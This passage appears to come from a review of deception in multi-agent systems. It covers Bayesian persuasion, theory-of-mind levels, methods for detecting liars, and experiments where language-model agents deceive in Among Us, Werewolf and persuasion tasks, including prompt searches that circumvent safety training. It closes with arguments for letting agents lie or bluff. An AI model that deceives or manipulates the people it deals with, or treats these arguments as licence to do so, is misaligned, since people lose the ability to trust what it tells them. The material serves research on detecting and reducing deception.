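| Guilty | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 |
| Judge's decision | Convicts all 60 | Acquits all 40 |

When the result points to guilt, the probability of guilt is 30/60 = 0.5, which is just enough for a conviction. The judge convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that only 30% are guilty.

Bayes' rule limits the prosecutor in only one way. The judge's beliefs after the investigation must average out to the belief she started with:

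0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3

The prosecutor can raise the judge's belief in guilt in some cases only by lowering it in others. Lowering it loses him no convictions, because she would have acquitted those defendants anyway. He therefore lets the investigation clear some defendants completely, which allows him to raise her belief to 0.5 for as many of the others as possible. If the share of guilty defendants is m, and m is below 0.5, he can get a share 2m of all defendants convicted.

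The judge gains nothing from this investigation. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right about 70 of the 100 defendants. With the evidence, she correctly acquits 40 and correctly convicts 30, so she is still right about 70.

The prosecutor doesn't lie or tell a half-truth. The judge correctly concludes from each report that the probability of guilt is either 0.5 or 0. The prosecutor steers her beliefs by deciding what both of them will find out. For the 30 innocent defendants she convicts, the evidence moves her estimate of the probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.5, further from the truth. But the prosecutor chose the investigation without knowing who these defendants would be, and he doesn't need her to believe anything he thinks is false.

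The prosecutor's success depends on commitment, which here means that he can't hide or change the result once he knows it. If he could, he would always report that the evidence pointed to guilt. The judge would ignore him, as Rayco ignores Sally, and acquit everyone. Losing the ability to lie therefore raises his conviction rate from 0 to 60%.

A dealer could use the same method by sending all its cars to an independent garage for an easy inspection. Suppose 30% of the cars are safe, and the inspection passes every safe car and three in seven of the unsafe ones. Buyers who want at least an even chance of a safe car will then buy the cars that pass, which are 60% of the total, and half of those will be unsafe. An artificial agent might commit itself by publishing a reporting program that it can't alter. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which uses language models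 as the sender and receiver, points out that long interaction can have a similar effect, because each side learns the other's strategy.

The prosecutor's plan fails if guilt is even slightly less common than he assumes. If only 25 out of 100 defendants were guilty, the same investigation would point to guilt for those 25 and for about 32 innocent defendants. The probability of guilt would then be about 0.44, and the judge would acquit everyone. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who doesn't know how common guilt is, although the judge does. A more accurate investigation would be safer for him, but fewer innocent people would be convicted, and he wants as many convictions as possible.

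### Levels of theory of mind

The judge knows the prosecutor's policy. A buyer that meets a dealer for the first time has to guess the dealer's policy, which may depend on what the dealer thinks about the buyer. Researchers rank agents by how many layers of this reasoning they carry out. They number the levels differently, but Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, start at −1:

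| Level | What the agent models | Example in the car sale |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Nothing about the other agent's mind | A dealer that simply reports what it believes |
| 0 | The other agent, but not what that agent thinks about it | A buyer that takes the dealer's statement at face value |
| 1 | What the other agent believes about it | A dealer that lies because it expects the buyer to believe it |
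| 2 | What the other agent believes about its view of that agent | A buyer that expects this lie and ignores the statement |

A level-3 dealer would allow for the buyer's suspicion, a level-4 buyer would allow for the dealer's adjustment, and so on. If the level-2 buyer believed the opposite of whatever it heard, as Sarkadi and colleagues' distrustful buyer does, a level-3 dealer with an unsafe car would mislead it by saying "unsafe". A level-4 buyer would foresee this and believe the statement, so a level-5 dealer would go back to saying "safe". The regress has no natural end, because every policy has a better reply one level up.

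### A buyer that hides its preferences

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) simulates a buyer and a seller who reason about each other in this way. The buyer misleads the seller through its choices instead of statements. The simulation uses an interactive POMDP, a framework that Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced in 2005. A POMDP models an agent that can't observe everything, so the agent assigns a probability to each possible situation and plans accordingly. In the interactive version, the agent is also uncertain about the other agent's beliefs. Gmytrasiewicz and Sarit Adhikari later extended this approach to communicative actions.

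An apple and an orange lie at opposite ends of a corridor. The buyer walks to one and eats it, gaining its value for that fruit minus the distance walked. The seller sees which fruit the buyer chose and how far it walked, then sets a price for each kind of fruit, and the buyer buys one. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, the two distances add up to 10, and so do the two prices.

Suppose that the apple is 1 step away and the orange 9, and that the buyer values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5. Assume also that buyers always take the better option, although in the simulation they sometimes don't. A level −1 buyer thinks only about the present choice and walks to the orange, gaining 0.5. A level-0 seller concludes that this buyer values oranges at 9 or more, and charges 9. A level-1 buyer foresees this and takes the apple instead, losing 0.5. The seller would expect the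 same choice from any buyer that valued apples above 1, so it learns little and charges about 5 for an orange. The level-1 buyer therefore ends up 1 worse off than the level −1 buyer on the first choice, but saves about 4 on the price of the orange.

A level-2 seller knows that a level-1 buyer will take a very close fruit whichever fruit it prefers, so the seller ignores this choice and charges the same for both. But if the buyer walks to the distant fruit, the seller treats this as strong evidence that the buyer prefers it, because the walk takes too much effort to be worth making as a trick.

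A level-3 buyer can do little against such a seller. It behaves much like a level-1 buyer and tries only small deceptions, mainly when the two fruits are about equally far away. Alon and colleagues measure how much the buyer's first choice reveals about its preferences, and find that a level-1 buyer reveals much less than a level −1 buyer, but a level-3 buyer reveals only slightly less than a level-1 buyer. They suggest that the benefits of deeper reasoning level off, at least in games like this one.

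The agents received no reward for deceiving or for being suspicious. Both behaviours arose because the agents maximised their own gains, could model each other and had conflicting interests. The simulated seller ignores signals that barely reduce the sender's gains, as the theory of cheap talk predicts, but still uses signals that reduce them substantially. However, it always assumes that the buyer is exactly one level of reasoning below it, and the two meet only once.

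Deep reasoning also takes a lot of computation. A level-k agent that considers M possible models of the other agent has to solve M^k planning problems. With ten models, that is 100 problems at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3. Alon and colleagues cite an estimate that people reason about 1.6 levels deep on average. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) limits its agents to second-order theory of mind, following an earlier finding that anything deeper has limited benefit.

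### Arms races in populations of agents

Each agent's level is fixed in the fruit game, but a population's levels can change in an evolutionary model, where strategies that earn more become more common. Sarkadi has used such models to study whether deception pushes agents towards deeper theory of mind. *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) introduces the Evolutionary Deception Game, in which some agents deceive and others investigate deception, at different levels of theory of mind. In the simulations, population size and social learning, where agents learn from each other, both affected which strategies dominated.

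Investigators had to reason one level deeper than the deceivers to dominate them. This created a cycle in which each side's success favoured opponents that reasoned more deeply. Higher levels of reasoning also affected deceivers and investigators differently.

These results seem to conflict with the fruit game, where deeper reasoning soon stops helping. The difference may be because the sceptical seller can protect itself by ignoring what the buyer does, whereas an investigator has to find out whether a particular agent is deceiving. In practice, the computation required would probably soon stop both sides from reasoning more deeply, and whichever side could compute one more level would have the advantage.

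*The Triangles of Dishonesty* (Sarkadi and Lewis, 2024) models how lies, bullshit and deception evolve in agent societies. Treating these separately makes sense because a test that catches lies may still miss bullshit and half-truths.

### What suspicion costs honest speakers

A hearer can protect itself from liars by ignoring all speakers, but it then loses what honest ones would have told it. When Rayco suspends judgement about Sally's ability, it loses the information that a high-ability Sally would truthfully have given. The prosecutor's judge has less of this problem because she knows how often his evidence wrongly points to guilt, so she can discount it by the right amount. A hearer that suspects a speaker but doesn't know its error rate may have to discard its claims entirely.

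Suspicion can also make a hearer see tricks that don't exist. In *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing*, Alon and colleagues give the example of a friend who doesn't wave back at you in the street. The friend may not have seen you, may have chosen to ignore you, or may have followed you there to upset you by pretending not to see you. Each explanation attributes one more level of reasoning to the friend than the last. In their simulations, agents that attributed too many levels of reasoning to their partners wrongly concluded that sincere partners were trying to trick them, reacted badly and earned less.

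Part of the problem is that an agent at level k models only partners at level k − 1. A level-2 buyer can't consider that a dealer might simply be reporting what it believes, since that would be a level −1 dealer. A better design would include honest and simple speakers among the possible partners and assign a probability to each. The buyer could then become more suspicious as evidence accumulated, without assuming from the start that every dealer was scheming.

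A buyer can also learn how much to trust each dealer from its record. Suppose that it sets its trust at

(h + 1) / (h + d + 2)

where h is the number of the dealer's statements that turned out true and d the number that turned out false. A new dealer starts at 0.5. If the buyer requires 0.75, an honest newcomer has to make two true statements before the buyer believes it, and may lose two sales as a result. A dealer with eight true statements has a trust of 0.9. It can then lie twice before the next lie takes it below the threshold, so it could be honest about cheap cars in order to lie about an expensive one. If it can also return under a new name after being caught, the buyer has to be harder on all newcomers, including honest ones. This method needs the buyer to find out afterwards whether each car was safe, and it treats an honest mistake as a lie.

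Checking claims with another source, such as a mechanic, is fairer to honest dealers because it can confirm what they say, but it costs money. Suppose the mechanic charges 100 and never makes a mistake, and buying an unsafe car would cost the buyer 2,000. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 5% of "safe" claims are false, since 0.05 × 2,000 = 100. Buyers therefore all check when the rate is above 5%, which makes lying unprofitable, and stop checking when it falls below 5%, which makes lying profitable again.

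If there are enough unsafe cars for lies to matter, the market settles where 5% of "safe" claims are false. The proportion of claims that buyers check depends on the dealer's payoffs. If a successful lie gains the dealer 500 and a failed one costs it 1,500, it breaks even when buyers check a quarter of its claims:

0.75 × 500 = 0.25 × 1,500

In this simple model, lowering the mechanic's fee reduces the proportion of false claims, while a heavier penalty only lets buyers check less often. Cross-checking fails if the second source is working with the dealer or got its information from the dealer.

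### Detecting an unfamiliar kind of opponent

A hearer may also notice that a speaker's behaviour doesn't fit any kind of agent it knows. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, designed this defence for agents facing opponents that reason more deeply than they do. Such an agent can notice the mismatch even though it lacks the deeper model of minds it would need to work out how its opponent is deceiving it.

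One test of the idea uses a bargaining game repeated for 12 rounds. In each round, a sender has one unit of money and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver accepts, both keep their shares, and if it refuses, both get nothing. The level-0 receiver thinks the sender is either random or one of two self-interested types that want to keep a certain minimum. Refusing low offers makes the self-interested types offer more but has no effect on a random sender, so the receiver does best to accept anything from a random sender.

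A level-1 sender exploits this by pretending to be random. It begins with a fairly high offer, which a self-interested sender would be unlikely to make, and then offers much less. The receiver still believes the sender is random, because a random sender is equally likely to make any sequence of offers, including a long run of low ones. On average, the sender keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects it to, depending on the minimum it wants.

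Alon and colleagues add two checks. The first tests whether the offers look typical of each type of sender. For types whose offers depend on what happened earlier, it uses the file-compression program gzip, because a sequence with too many repeated offers compresses unusually well. The second tests whether the receiver has earned about as much as it should have from that type. If a type fails either check, the receiver rules it out permanently. When no types are left, the receiver refuses every remaining offer.

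This punishes both sides, but the threat changes the sender's behaviour. A level-1 sender can simulate the receiver, so it knows what will trigger the checks. It still pretends to be random, but has to vary its offers and give away more. With one choice of settings, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. Senders that wanted to keep at least half the money often didn't take part, because they couldn't pass the checks and still make a profit.

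With strict settings, this protection often makes the receiver mistake a sender that really is random for a fraud and refuse offers it should have accepted. The deceiver can adjust its offers to avoid the checks, but the random sender can't, so the speaker most affected by false alarms is one that isn't trying to manipulate anyone. Alon and colleagues found no settings that worked best against every sender. The checks can even reject a sender for being unexpectedly generous, although a designer could change this.

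They suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of confidence, so that the receiver doesn't break off relations after one odd offer. They also discuss Piazza and colleagues, who found that deceivers do well against hearers whose behaviour is fixed or whose learning is biased. A detector with fixed settings is predictable in the same way, so a deceiver can exploit it.

How strict a detector should be also depends on how common liars are. Suppose 5% of speakers lie, and a detector flags 90% of the liars and 10% of the honest speakers. Out of 1,000 speakers, it flags 45 liars and 95 honest ones, so about two-thirds of those it flags are honest. According to *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations*, people are generally poor at detecting deception. Believing speakers by default, as in Truth-Default Theory, makes sense where lies are rare and each one does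 little harm, but a buyer spending its savings on car1 should still pay for the mechanic.

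## What experiments with language-model agents show

In the models described so far, a programmer or theorist decided what each agent could believe and how it would respond to a message. A researcher can inspect much less in a dealer built on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text how to continue a conversation. The dealer has no belief base where the researcher can look up ¬safe(car1). It doesn't label its messages tell or ask-if, so the researcher has to decide afterwards which speech act each sentence performed. It also has no hand-written rule for when to give a false answer, like Sarkadi and colleagues' ASK1.

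Researchers can ask a model to write out its reasoning before it speaks, but the same model generates that text, and it may not match the process that produced the answer. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that when language-model agents work together, people need to be able to audit their belief updates. It uses "belief" as a working term, without claiming that the models have beliefs like a person's.

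Cicero, which researchers at Meta built in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy, combined a planning program with a language model and played at a human level. As Li and colleagues describe it, the researchers used a set of "intents" to control what the language model wrote. An observer with access to the intents could in principle compare a message with the plan behind it. Most later agents have no separate planner, so researchers have to infer the agents' aims from their behavior.

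### Reading belief and intention from behaviour

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, define belief and intention by what an agent does. A structural causal game is a diagram of which facts and decisions affect which others, together with the probabilities and payoffs. A researcher can change one part of it, such as what a player knows, and work out what the players would then do. The definitions, for a speaker S and a target T, are:

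- An agent believes φ if it acts as though it knows that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had known that φ was false.
- An agent intends to influence something if that influence was its reason for acting, so it would have chosen differently if the effect had already been achieved.
- S deceives T about φ if S intends to bring about T's decision, T believes φ, φ is false, and S does not believe φ.

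The main example is a war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and knows its own strength. It either defends or retreats, and the enemy sees this choice before deciding whether to attack. The army gets 2 points if the enemy doesn't attack. It also gets 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The enemy gets 1 point for attacking a weak army or leaving a strong one alone.

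In one equilibrium, the army always defends and the enemy attacks only armies that retreat. A weak army deceives the enemy by defending, which gets it 2 instead of the 1 it would get by retreating. The enemy falsely believes that the weak army is strong, because it acts as though that were true and would have attacked if it had known otherwise. The army intends to prevent the attack, because a weak army would retreat if the enemy never attacked. The army doesn't count as believing that it is strong, because it would defend whether it was strong or weak.

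The definition excludes honest errors. A tennis umpire who sincerely calls a ball in when it was out gives the player a false belief, but the umpire shares that belief.

The main weakness, which Ward and colleagues acknowledge, is that behaviour may not reveal what an agent believes or intends. Suppose a dealer calls every car safe and mistakenly thinks that car1 is safe. It would have called car1 safe even if it had known the car was unsafe, so under the definition it doesn't believe that car1 is safe. It therefore counts as deceiving the buyer, even though it thinks its statement is true.

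Treating belief as all or nothing is also a problem. The enemy in the war game may know that one defending army in ten is weak, and decide not to attack because the odds favour holding back. Ward and colleagues accept that measuring belief by degree might be more precise.

They propose preventing deception by changing what the agent is rewarded for. In *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (2022), Ward, Toni and Belardinelli announced work on a constraint on the reward function that would remove the incentive to deceive. The 2023 paper names a framework for this, path-specific objectives, in which the designer rewards an agent only for effects it achieves by permitted routes. In the war game, a designer could train the army as though its choice had no effect on the enemy's decision. A weak army would then retreat, because retreating gains it 1 and appears to lose it nothing.

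Neither paper tests the idea. It would leave the honest weak army worse off, because the army gets attacked and ends up with 1 instead of 2. The idea would also be hard to apply to a dealer in conversation, because even good advice influences the buyer's decision. The designer would have to separate that influence from influence that depends on a false belief.

### 1,100 games of *Among Us*

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) studies what language-model agents say when they have a reason to mislead. The agents played a text version of *Among Us*, a game in which most players are crewmates with tasks to complete and a few are secretly impostors who kill crewmates. If a player finds a body or calls an emergency meeting, the survivors hold three rounds of discussion and then vote on whom to eject. Crewmates win by finishing their tasks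 or ejecting every impostor, and impostors win once they equal the crewmates in number.

Milkowski and Weninger ran 100 games with each of 11 combinations of crewmates and impostors. Every player was a copy of Llama 3.2, which Meta released in 2024, with instructions that gave its role, its objectives and the rules. Impostors won more often than crewmates. The crew did better in games with more ejections, but the number of discussions and the length of what agents said made little difference.

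Another language model, Google's Gemini, classified 34,882 utterances, first by speech act. Directives, such as "Let's all check Electrical next", made up 99.3% of what crewmates said and 98.1% of what impostors said. Representatives, which assert that something is true, made up 0.5% for crewmates and 1.7% for impostors. The difference is statistically reliable and fits the idea that impostors need more denials and explanations.

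But the shares are doubtful. Gemini classified all the utterances three times and gave only 40.9% of them the same label each time. If 98% of the labels in each run had been directives, at least 94% of the utterances would have received the same label in all three runs. The shares must therefore depend heavily on which run or combination of runs they come from. Two people who labelled a sample of 50 utterances agreed on 72%, so at least one of them chose a label other than directive for 14 of the 50.

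Gemini was more consistent when it sorted utterances by type of deception, giving 87.2% of them the same label in all three runs. It agreed with human coders on 86% of a sample of 50, while the human coders agreed with each other on 73%. Equivocation here means vague or noncommittal language that misleads, falsification means stating something false, and concealment means leaving out a relevant fact:

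| Label | Share of utterances labelled for deception | Correlation with number of ejections | Odds ratio for winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | 91.2% | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Falsification | 2.2% | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| Concealment | 0.7% | 0.09 | 0.96 |
| Missing or unclassifiable | 6.0% | Not given | 0.77 |

An odds ratio of 1 means that more of that kind of speech did not change the odds of winning. None of the four ratios differs from 1 by more than chance could explain, so neither form of deception, equivocating or saying something false, had a reliable effect on who won.

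Milkowski and Weninger attribute the correlations with ejections to social pressure, with impostors becoming more evasive as suspicion grows. That may be right, but games with more ejections also tend to contain more speech of every kind, because each ejection requires a meeting and each meeting gives everyone more chances to speak.

The large share of equivocation may also include a lot of innocent talk, because the analysis covers crewmates as well as impostors and has no label for honest statements. The example given for equivocation is "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened," which an impostor could use to mislead but a crewmate could say truthfully. Concealment, by contrast, may be undercounted. Under Sakama and colleagues' formula, an impostor withholds information whenever it speaks without admitting its role and intends the others not to find out. A coder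 that looks for omissions in individual utterances will miss most of this.

Milkowski and Weninger suggest that developers' training discourages models from stating falsehoods but leaves them free to be vague. Testing this would require comparing them with a model that hadn't received such training. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that a weak model speaks vaguely because it has lost track of the game.

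Language models don't always use vague statements instead of false ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human and language-model persuaders tried to convince people of an assigned answer, which could be false. The persuaders made misleading statements without also making false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations, or 1.4%. The different tasks may account for this, since an impostor only has to avoid attention, while a persuader with a false answer has to argue for it. Judges also agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category, so comparing the two studies' figures directly would be unwise.

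### Training a sender to lie at the right rate

Milkowski and Weninger's impostors gained no measurable benefit from deception, but nobody had optimised what the impostors said. Li and colleagues optimised what language models said in games of Bayesian persuasion, in which the sender commits to a policy in advance. The models played these games in ordinary prose.

In one game, a professor writes letters for students, a third of whom are strong. An employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 whenever the employer hires anyone. In theory, the professor should recommend every strong student and just under half of the weak ones. The employer then hires almost two-thirds of all students, since a recommended student is still slightly more likely to be strong than weak.

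In one of the other two games, the police announce where they are patrolling and drivers decide whether to speed. The other is a version of Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom in which the prosecutor chooses which existing evidence to present instead of designing an investigation. He can therefore lie about a defendant he knows to be innocent.

The sender and receiver were both Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards. Li and colleagues didn't retrain it. They searched for the best instructions to give it, such as which tone to write in:

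1. Give each side a few possible instructions and estimate the payoffs when the models follow them.
2. Calculate how often each side should use each instruction.
3. Ask a language model to propose a better instruction for each side, given what the other side is doing.
4. Add the new instructions and repeat until neither side finds another.

To represent commitment, they showed the receiver the parts of the sender's instructions that shaped its message.

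They compared the results with the theoretical optimum and with agents that learned by trial and error to send simple signals, reducing each message to one of two signals, such as "recommend" or "don't recommend". After ten rounds of the search, the players' possible gain from switching to their best responses had fallen to about 0.1, so play was close to equilibrium. Performance was slightly worse with unrestricted prose, which the comparison methods couldn't handle, but the sender still learned to tell the truth whenever the truth helped it, for example about strong students.

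In a longer version, the same two agents met five times and the receiver remembered earlier meetings. Early in the search, the sender was mostly honest. It lied more after discovering that lying helped it, then lied less because the receiver punished it by ignoring its messages, and settled at a fairly low rate of lying.

Li and colleagues found that Llama's safety training made it less likely to hide information, so they added a step in which a model scored how well each message hid the truth and the sender then revised the message. Without this step, the search still found instructions that produced deception, and the final rates of lying and honesty barely changed.

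Removing the commitment also had little effect on lying, which is harder to explain because, in the theory, the receiver should then ignore the sender. Li and colleagues suggest that the sender was protecting its reputation, as it would if it faced a series of receivers. The receiver, a small language model, may also not reason about the sender's motives in the way the theory assumes. The same model also wrote the student descriptions, predicted the receiver's choices and classified the messages, so any weakness it has could affect the whole experiment.

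### What the listener comes to believe

Li and colleagues counted lies and payoffs, but a count of lies misses half-truths, which a dealer could use to leave the buyer with a false belief. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) gives an example with human listeners. When researchers restricted OpenAI's GPT-4o to true claims, it still found largely effective ways to mislead people into believing conspiracy theories.

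Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, therefore measure how far a conversation moves the listener from the truth. They call this belief misalignment:

(distance from the truth after − distance from the truth before) / number of the speaker's utterances

Suppose car1 is unsafe, has old brakes and has had several owners. A buyer initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of three false claims: that it is safe, that its brakes are new and that it has had one owner. The buyer's distance from the truth is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5. After two remarks by the dealer, the buyer raises the probability of "safe" to 0.9 and leaves the other two unchanged, so the distance is 1.9. The misalignment is (1.9 − 1.5) / 2 = 0.2. It would be the same whether the dealer lied about safety or truthfully mentioned last spring's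 inspection.

This measure resembles the success-only definitions of deception because it doesn't depend on what the speaker believes or intends. An honest mistake therefore raises the score. Withholding the state of the brakes adds nothing to the score if the buyer's view of them doesn't change. Because of the division, a dealer could also halve its score by adding two remarks about the weather.

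Abdulhai and colleagues tested the belief misalignment measure on four kinds of conversation, in which one language model tried to get another to view a house, adopt a healthier lifestyle, give to charity or agree on how to divide some items. A separate language model estimated the listener's beliefs. Twenty people rated how deceptive the speaker was in 60 of the conversations. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with belief misalignment, 0.74 with how much the listener's beliefs changed in any direction, and 0.61 with a count of false statements. The sample is probably too small to show which of the first two measures matches people's ratings better.

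Abdulhai and colleagues scored eight models on a deception measure, which they rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The models averaged 0.41 without being instructed to deceive. The score does not measure the share of statements that were deceptive. A language-model judge that examined utterances individually called about 26% of them deceptive.

They also compared models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests and usually to be safer:

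| Model | House viewing | Health advice | Charity | Dividing items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| The same, instruction-tuned | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| The same, instruction-tuned | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

The tuned models scored lower on deception when giving health advice and higher when trying to get a buyer to view a house. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models more deceptive in strategic tasks, but their figures support this only for the house task. When the task was dividing items, tuning lowered the smaller model's score and didn't change the larger one's. Still, the house task is the one most like the dealer's, and the larger tuned model had the highest score of the eight models on that task.

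They then trained the smaller Llama on the house task with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and penalised belief misalignment. Its misalignment score was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary tuned version, but its task success was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. Training on a filtered set of example conversations reduced the misalignment score less, to 0.25, but left success at 0.52. Telling a larger Llama model to be truthful didn't work, as it scored 0.75 for misalignment.

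These results depend on the language model that estimated the listener's beliefs. A dealer trained against that estimate might learn to mislead real buyers in ways the estimator doesn't detect. Asking human buyers what they believed after talking to the trained dealer would be a better test.

### Which speakers a listener believes

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, asked the listening models what they believed. In the game Werewolf, villagers try to identify the players who are secretly wolves. From 200 games played by language models, the researchers collected 1,224 messages in which one player cast suspicion on another. They gave 40 models the history of each game from a villager's point of view. Each model rated how likely the accuser and the accused were to be wolves, from −3 to +3, then read the message and reported how its view had changed.

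The models already had some idea who the wolves were. Before the message, those with more than 10 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, rated real wolves about 1.3 points higher than real villagers. The message then usually made the models more suspicious of the accused and less suspicious of the accuser. The table gives the average change in suspicion of the accused, according to how the model had rated the accuser:

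| Accuser | Model trusted the accuser | Neutral | Model distrusted the accuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villager, all models | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Wolf, all models | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Wolf, models of at least 30 billion parameters | 1.00 | 0.60 | −0.12 |

Yang and colleagues describe the models as too ready to believe accusers they trust, because a trusted wolf was as persuasive as a trusted villager. But a player that can't see the roles should react the same way to two players it trusts equally. The size of the change does suggest that the models made little allowance for a trusted player being wrong or lying.

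On average, the language models still moved slightly towards believing what a distrusted accuser said, though the larger models mostly disregarded it. The buyer in Sarkadi and colleagues' 2019 model, by contrast, believed the opposite of whatever a distrusted dealer said. The language models behaved more like a buyer that suspends judgement.

A wolf's best plan against such listeners is to earn their trust first. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of a wolf that helps eliminate a fellow wolf. The others conclude that the surviving wolf must be good, and it can exploit their trust later.

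Yang and colleagues discuss the limits of their method. They showed each model its earlier rating before asking how its view had changed, which may have anchored its answer. Werewolf is also full of accusations, so the models may be more credulous there than in a negotiation. The set of messages is more reliable than the labels in the *Among Us* study, because the automated coder had to identify only suspicions and accusations, and human coders agreed with it on 144 of 150 examples.

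A deceiver can also change what a whole group concludes. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), each agent in a group saw only part of a story, and together they had to work out a fact. Each of three models went through 120 stories per condition. A deceptive agent led some groups to a false answer and left others unable to agree, and the direction of the effect was the same for all three models. A count of false beliefs would miss the undecided groups, although the deceiver had stopped them from finding the truth.

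### Assigned roles, stronger models and honest mistakes

An agent playing an impostor or a wolf has to deceive, so these games don't show how often a model would mislead someone without being asked. The house seller is better evidence, because it was told only to persuade the buyer to visit. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) used a game about sustainability in which agents could declare what they intended to do next. Some declared one thing and did another, though they almost never chose backstabbing, which the paper treats as the worst kind of lie. Explicit permission to deceive made lying more common, and a record of past behaviour made it less effective. Even here, the designers had built a game in which an agent could gain from a false declaration.

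Results from small models may not apply to stronger ones. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a version of GPT-3 failed at deception even in simple scenarios, while the later GPT-4 succeeded. In Hoodwinked, another game of hidden killers, killers controlled by GPT-4 escaped more often than those controlled by smaller models. Deception may therefore have failed to help Llama 3.2 win *Among Us* because the model deceives badly. Stronger models may also be harder to fool, as the larger ones were in Werewolf when they distrusted the accuser. The 40 models in that study did not include the leading commercial systems.

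Finally, a language model can say something false by mistake. If an impostor claims to have been in Medbay when it was in Electrical, a researcher can tell from the game's log that the claim is false, but not whether the agent remembered where it had been. Milkowski and Weninger recorded the reasoning that each agent wrote before speaking, and this might help, but their deception labels apply to the utterances. A researcher could also stop the game and ask the agent where it had been, in a setting where it has nothing to gain by lying. A correct answer would make an honest mistake less likely, although the change of setting might affect what the model recalls.

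Deception is harder to distinguish from honest mistakes when agents learn from each other. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), some agents plant false claims in messages and simulated web articles. Honest agents may believe, remember and republish these claims, so a false belief can persist after the deceivers have left. An agent that repeats such a claim in good faith misleads its readers without deceiving them. To find the deceiver, a researcher has to trace the claim back to the agent that invented it.

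## Whether agents should be able to deceive, and the risks if they can

The designer of the dealer agent has to decide whether it may ever mislead a buyer. Few people would defend its lie about car1, but people sometimes mislead each other for better reasons, and some of those reasons also apply to software acting on their behalf.

### Arguments for permitting some deception

Will Bridewell and Alistair Isaac argue in their 2017 chapter *White Lies on Silver Tongues* that robots need to be able to deceive. Ordinary politeness often involves deception, such as praising a bad meal, and a robot that can't take part will get on badly with people. They think we should judge deception by the speaker's ulterior motive, a goal that the speaker ranks above conversational norms such as truthfulness. Sparing the cook's feelings is a good motive, and selling an unsafe car is a bad one. Sarkadi and colleagues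 also cite them for the claim that a machine needs a theory of mind both to deceive and to detect deception. If so, a robot that can detect deception already has much of what it needs to deceive.

The public seems to accept some deception by robots. AIhub reports a survey in which almost 500 people judged robots in three deceptive scenarios. They accepted a robot's lie about the outside world if it spared someone pain, but not a lie about the robot's own capabilities.

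White lies are a poor model for the car sale, though. Nobody has shown that the buyer's agent has feelings, so a kind lie to it would have to benefit a person instead. Judging lies by motive also makes the verdict depend heavily on who is judging, and the dealer's owner would presumably judge his own motives favorably.

A stronger argument for letting agents deceive is that a lie can protect someone. In an example from United Nations University, Taku arrives in a village with a gun and asks Thandi where to find Thuso, whom he wants to punish. If Thandi lies, she gains time to call the police. A personal assistant agent could face the same choice if a stalker's agent asked it for its user's address.

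Usually the assistant can protect private information by refusing to answer, as long as it refuses whatever the true answer is. Suppose a seller asks a buyer's agent, "Can your client pay more than 8,000?" An agent that says no when the answer is no, and declines to comment when it is yes, gives the answer away. If it always declines, the seller learns nothing and isn't lied to. Refusal is not enough for Thandi, because Taku can threaten her or search the village, while a lie sends him somewhere else. Protection therefore justifies lying mainly in emergencies, and someone who wanted an agent to lie could falsely claim there was an emergency.

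In their 2004 paper *When Is It Okay to Lie?*, Elizabeth Sklar, Simon Parsons and Mathew Davies present a model of lying, which Heidenreich reviews. The model gives no ethical answer to the title's question, because it tests only whether the agent can defend its lie with invented arguments and does not account for whom the lie would hurt.

Bluffing in negotiation is easier to defend because both sides expect it. Sarkadi cites work by Johnathan Mell and colleagues in which people became more willing to let their agents deceive as they gained negotiating experience. This suggests that people want agents that can deceive, though the people studied stood to gain from the deception.

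Suppose the buyer would pay up to 8,000 for a different, sound car, and its owner would accept as little as 6,000. The buyer's agent says it can't go above 6,500, and the seller's agent says it can't go below 7,500. If each agent believes the other, they miss a deal that would have left the buyer and seller 2,000 better off in total. If neither believes the other, the bluffs only keep each side's limit private, which refusing to state a limit would also have done. A bluff therefore helps an agent more than silence would only if it deceives the other side. A marketplace could still reasonably permit bluffs about price limits and forbid lies about the car's condition, because a buyer can always refuse a bad price but may not discover worn brakes until after the sale.

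### Arguments against

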